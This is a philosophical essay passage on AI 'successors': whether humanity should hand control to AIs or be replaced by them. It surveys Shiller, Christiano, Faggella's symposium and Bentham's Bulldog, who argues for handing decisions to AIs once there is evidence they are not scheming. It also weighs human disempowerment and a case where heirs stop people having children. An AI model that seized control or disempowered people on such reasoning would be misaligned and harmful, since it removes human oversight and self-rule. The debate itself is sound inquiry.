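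The unease is reasonable, because guidance could mean giving up a great deal. According to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Hanson worries that a civilisation determined to stop its values drifting might not settle other stars for a billion years. But a society needn't try to keep all its values fixed. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Katja says she wouldn't mind coming to like different foods, as long as she still valued eating food she liked, but she would mind if AIs wanted only profit. Robin answers that people want profit already, and Katja replies that they really want other people to like them. By her reasoning, a society could let its music, marriage customs and religion change while trying hard to make sure that its descendants still cared when somebody was in pain.

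### What human children share

Many people would say that human children need little or none of this guidance because they share a nature with their parents. A boy may reject his father's religion and politics, but like his father he was once small and helpless, and he feels hunger, grief and embarrassment. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson says that if AIs really are far less aligned with us, our human descendants must be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster, and he asks how sure we are of that. We have some reason to be fairly sure, since very few grown children kill their parents, even among those who strongly dislike them.

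Invented figures show how much a shared nature could matter. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of its parents' values. After ten generations 35% of the original values remain, and after fifty only 0.5%. Now suppose that human nature holds 40% of the values in place and only the rest can drift. After ten generations the share is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.61,$$

and it never falls below 0.4. If something like this is true, Hanson's comparison between AIs and future humans is unfair, because drift among humans has a limit.

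But human nature limits how far values can change only while that nature stays the same. In the case of the ten generations, parents alter their children's bodies and minds, and could alter whatever keeps values in place. So the objection is stronger for ordinary descendants than for posthuman ones.

Carlsmith raises a different doubt in *An even deeper atheism*. People who worry about AI often agree with Yudkowsky that value is fragile, so a powerful mind with slightly wrong values would produce a future with almost nothing good in it. Humans share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and upbringing, but nobody has shown that this makes us similar enough to escape the same argument. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe in which people repeat one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky thinks would be worthless. Two utilitarians may agree about almost everything today,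 but with unlimited power, one who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while one who wants only to end suffering would empty it. Taken to its extreme, the argument makes everybody a danger to everybody else, and even makes you a danger to your earlier self once a book has changed you slightly.

Carlsmith disagrees, since he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who trusts human children because small differences in values don't ruin everything has to allow that an AI with roughly human values might not ruin everything either. The real disagreement between the two sides seems to be about how much an AI's values can differ from ours before the outcome is ruined. That is partly an empirical question, and appeals to kinship don't answer it.

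### Stepping aside for better lives

The arguments so far concern heirs who will appear whether or not we want them. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should create them deliberately and let humanity end. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, hopeless desires and bodies that wear out. He adds the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should make later generations much better off whenever the sacrifice would be fairly small, even if different beings then come to exist. He concludes that we should leave the planet to artificial creatures, because land, energy and effort are limited and they would make better use of them.

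The principle is less strange than the conclusion. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit, even though the people who suffered as a result would not otherwise have existed. No particular person would be worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller doubts that we can accept this while denying that we should choose a better future when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

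He rules out force and suicide. Generations would get smaller and smaller until humanity ended, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He wouldn't ban anyone from having human children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do.

Being replaced might be a substantial loss for us, since many people want children and grandchildren more than anything else and might not see a clever machine as a substitute. Shiller also considers improving humans instead, but answers that building new creatures would be easier than repairing old ones, and that humans take up a lot of room. But if both were possible, improvement would give the better life to someone who already exists, an advantage to which he gives no weight.

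Shiller finds it hard to name anything valuable in us that we couldn't replace, apart from being natural, which he thinks is arbitrary to prize. Cohen's conservatism offers another candidate, since it holds that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, whatever could replace it. The principle also applies to the artificial creatures, which ought to step aside once they can design better ones, as should their replacements. This would stop only if somebody produced creatures whose lives couldn't be improved. Shiller hopes for lives of "optimal well-being", but it would be surprising if the first attempt achieved them. He admits that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

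Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, give a successor a more modest role. They think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. In their view, it would be useful to think about a successor that could hand down what was valuable in us only if a climate disaster or an incurable virus brought humanity to the brink of extinction. This is much closer to how parents think about a guardian, whom they choose carefully and hope their children never need.

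### Which heirs would be good ones?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI safe, asked which AIs would make good successors if we failed to build an aligned one. By "aligned" he means that the AI is trying to do what we want. He defined a good successor as an AI he would rather hand control to than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If we score extinction as 0 and an aligned AI as 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to be nearly as good as an aligned AI.

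Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters morally from whether we would be happy with what it would do with the universe. Sympathetic people may confuse the two, but an AI's welfare could matter even if we would dislike what it did. Christiano thinks people who expect to be proud of our AI descendants are picturing children, when they could as easily picture corporations. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxies, maximising something like profit, might have no value. He also expects companies to be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve our sympathy, so our feelings about them may be poor evidence of whether they do.

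Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs might be good successors. Most of us would hesitate to wipe out a civilisation on a distant planet for our own benefit, and by the golden rule we might owe similar consideration to minds we could create. In one example, which he calls implausible, we simulate the evolution of life until an intelligent civilisation appears inside the computer. If it is the kind of civilisation that would do the same for others, we hand it the real world. It would never have tried to serve us, but it would have a history much like ours. When he wrote, he guessed that choosing good successors could recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by building unaligned AI, though he thought further reflection might change that estimate to zero or to over 90%.

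He still prefers an aligned AI because it keeps our options open. We could take centuries to work out what we want and then still hand over to a successor, but we couldn't take back a universe we had given away. This seems right, and more generally, when nobody knows whether a change is growth, the choice that can be undone is usually better.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply to Christiano, attributes much of the pessimism about unaligned AI to the stereotype of a machine that cares only about paperclips. People assume that an AI's preferences will be alien or random unless we make extraordinary efforts. The stereotype may well be misleading, since AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But Christiano's worry about PepsiCo still applies, because a corporation isn't alien or random either.

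### The worthy successor and the handover

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel he could accept it if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and in that sense our spirit would live on.

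Nobody minds replacing a torch. If people matter only because they carry consciousness, Faggella is right, but a daughter doesn't think of her mother that way. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This explains why we may take our own side, but it doesn't show that our successors' lives would have no value, since those lives would be valuable to them.

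In November 2025 Carlsmith said that the successor should be a wiser civilisation. People alive now could belong to that civilisation and help make it wiser. For them the change would be more like growing up than leaving an inheritance.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written during a visit to the research group Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should eventually let AIs make most of the decisions that matter, because they could become more virtuous than people, much better at hard decisions, and much faster. These AIs should reflect on moral questions and change their minds for good reasons. The conditions for handing over include strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, proven skill at philosophy, and success with smaller tasks first. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between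 reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world left to muddle along would have less than a tenth of that, or less than 1% of what is possible. Much of the urgency of the case for handing over depends on these guesses.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the fear that AIs would have alien values by arguing that human values will drift too unless somebody locks them in. Locking them in would be terrible, on this view, just as it would have been if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. If values must change, we should want them to change through reflection. This improves on Hanson's argument because it offers a way to guide the drift. It also assumes we can recognise good reflection in minds that reason better than we do. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing the AIs against professional philosophers and, once we trust them, asking them whether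 there are moral truths at all. But the sisters who studied philosophy and nursed the dying in opposite orders would both have passed such tests, and they ended up disagreeing.

The essay also compares the handover to later generations running the world and disagreeing with us, which people already accept. But parents hand over control because they are going to die. In the proposed handover, healthy adults would give up control for good while still alive, which is closer to signing over power of attorney at forty. On Schapiro's account, being a better reasoner gives nobody a claim to rule an adult. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess, but in chess everyone agrees about what counts as winning.

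Bentham's Bulldog replies to the charge of disenfranchisement that most future minds will be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more of them. Power could pass to digital minds peacefully if they were given the vote and came to outnumber humans. If such minds have interests, it would be wrong to ignore them. But whoever builds a trillion voters also decides what most of them will care about, at least to begin with, and could win an election that way, which no human parents have been able to do by having children. As a compromise, humans could keep the solar system while AIs took charge of everything further away, which would satisfy many people who care mainly about what happens near home.

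By the autumn of 2026 the argument had spread well beyond philosophy. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man building AI at a large company said it wasn't his preferred outcome but he could see no other. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company did, but Williams argues that his writings suggest otherwise. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to the whole idea, including the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that we ask a godlike and benevolent AI to arrange the universe as it sees fit. The general public seems to agree with Zhou. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular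 world*, reports a poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who didn't regard these utopias as desirable.

### Better for whom?

Some moral views count only benefits and harms to particular people. On these views, the changes over the ten generations may be good. If parents give their newborn daughter a better memory, she gains, and if each generation does the same, someone gains at every step. (If they choose a different embryo instead, a different girl exists and nobody gains.) The heirs benefit no one who would have existed anyway, so even a small loss to living people would count against creating them. But Bentham's Bulldog notes that some versions of these views support creating happy minds that are psychologically continuous with existing people, and that others may imply that no such future is better or worse than another.

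Impersonal views treat the two cases alike, since all that matters is how good the resulting world is. Suppose the same resources could support 10 billion humans with a well-being of 50 each, or 30 billion heirs with 80 each. In billions of units, the totals are 500 and 2,400. If we aren't sure that the heirs would be conscious, and unconscious heirs would be worth nothing, then replacing ourselves has the higher expected value whenever the chance that they are conscious is above

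$$\frac{500}{2400} \approx 0.21.$$

So somebody who simply maximised expected well-being would accept a 75% risk of leaving behind a world where nobody feels anything. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the view. Its defenders can reply, in line with Christiano's point about keeping options open, that we should wait until we know more about consciousness, but waiting only postpones the choice.

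Views that are partial to humanity distinguish the cases most sharply. Each of the ten generations loves its own children, so loyalty can pass from one generation to the next even if the first would find the last bewildering. Frick's reason for sustaining humanity would apply as long as the descendants still counted as humanity. Nothing comparable links people to heirs they merely leave behind. People might become attached to artificial minds they had taught and lived with for many years, as adoptive parents do to their children, but an argument can't create that attachment.

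| What counts | Ten generations | The heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to particular people | Good if each child gains and nobody else loses | No gain to anyone who would exist anyway |
| How good the world is | Depends on how good the lives are | Depends on how good the lives are |
| Loyalty to humanity | Acceptable while each generation sees the next as its own | A loss, unless people come to see the heirs as theirs |

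### People who would rather stay as they are

Nearly everyone in this debate rejects force, and Shiller does so explicitly. But it is hard to see how humanity could die out completely without force. If every couple agreed to have only one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and going from eight billion people to one would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years. Suppose, though, that 1% of people ignored the plan and had three children per couple, and that children on both sides followed their parents' example. By the fifth generation, the people ignoring the plan would outnumber everyone else by more than two to one, and humanity would continue through them.

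Shiller would allow small human communities to continue in "trivial numbers" for the sake of diversity. But keeping the numbers trivial would take force, which he has promised not to use. If he keeps that promise, the old population doesn't die out, and the two kinds of mind have to live side by side. A majority can reasonably vote for higher taxes on everyone, and its members may choose to have no children, but they can't make that choice for a couple who want four.

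Pressure can also be gentler. If posthumans or AIs did all the work worth paying for, a woman might agree to enhancement because she couldn't otherwise support her family, and her agreement would be weak evidence that the change was good for her. The ten generations would have this problem too, since parents who would have liked an ordinary son might alter him because every other child in his class had been altered.

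Some people might want to change but be unable to. At Faggella's symposium, a biologist who hoped to merge with AI told Samuel that only a select group would make it through. All children get a turn at being adults, and Franklin-Hall relies on this when he defends restrictions on adolescents. People shut out of a posthuman future would put up with something similar without ever getting their turn.

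How those who stay human are treated matters even when nobody dies. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, distinguishes replacement from disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer run things. Torres was prompted by Elon Musk's remark that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for "a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Many readers thought Musk was calling for our replacement. Disempowerment is less terrible, and with kind rulers it might be comfortable. But it would put adults back under the control that Tomlin thinks makes childhood worse, without the usual excuse that they will grow out of it.

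Whether it is good for the heirs to replace us therefore depends a good deal on how it happens. Suppose that a virus has already made everyone infertile, and the last few thousand people spend their old age teaching artificial minds to play the cello and argue about Aristotle. Most views would approve, including those of Lavazza and Vilaça. Suppose instead that people are healthy and want grandchildren, but the heirs or their makers prevent it. The same minds may play the same music, but views that count harms to particular people would condemn what happened, and so would anyone loyal to humanity. An impersonal view could still approve if the music was good enough and enough minds enjoyed it.
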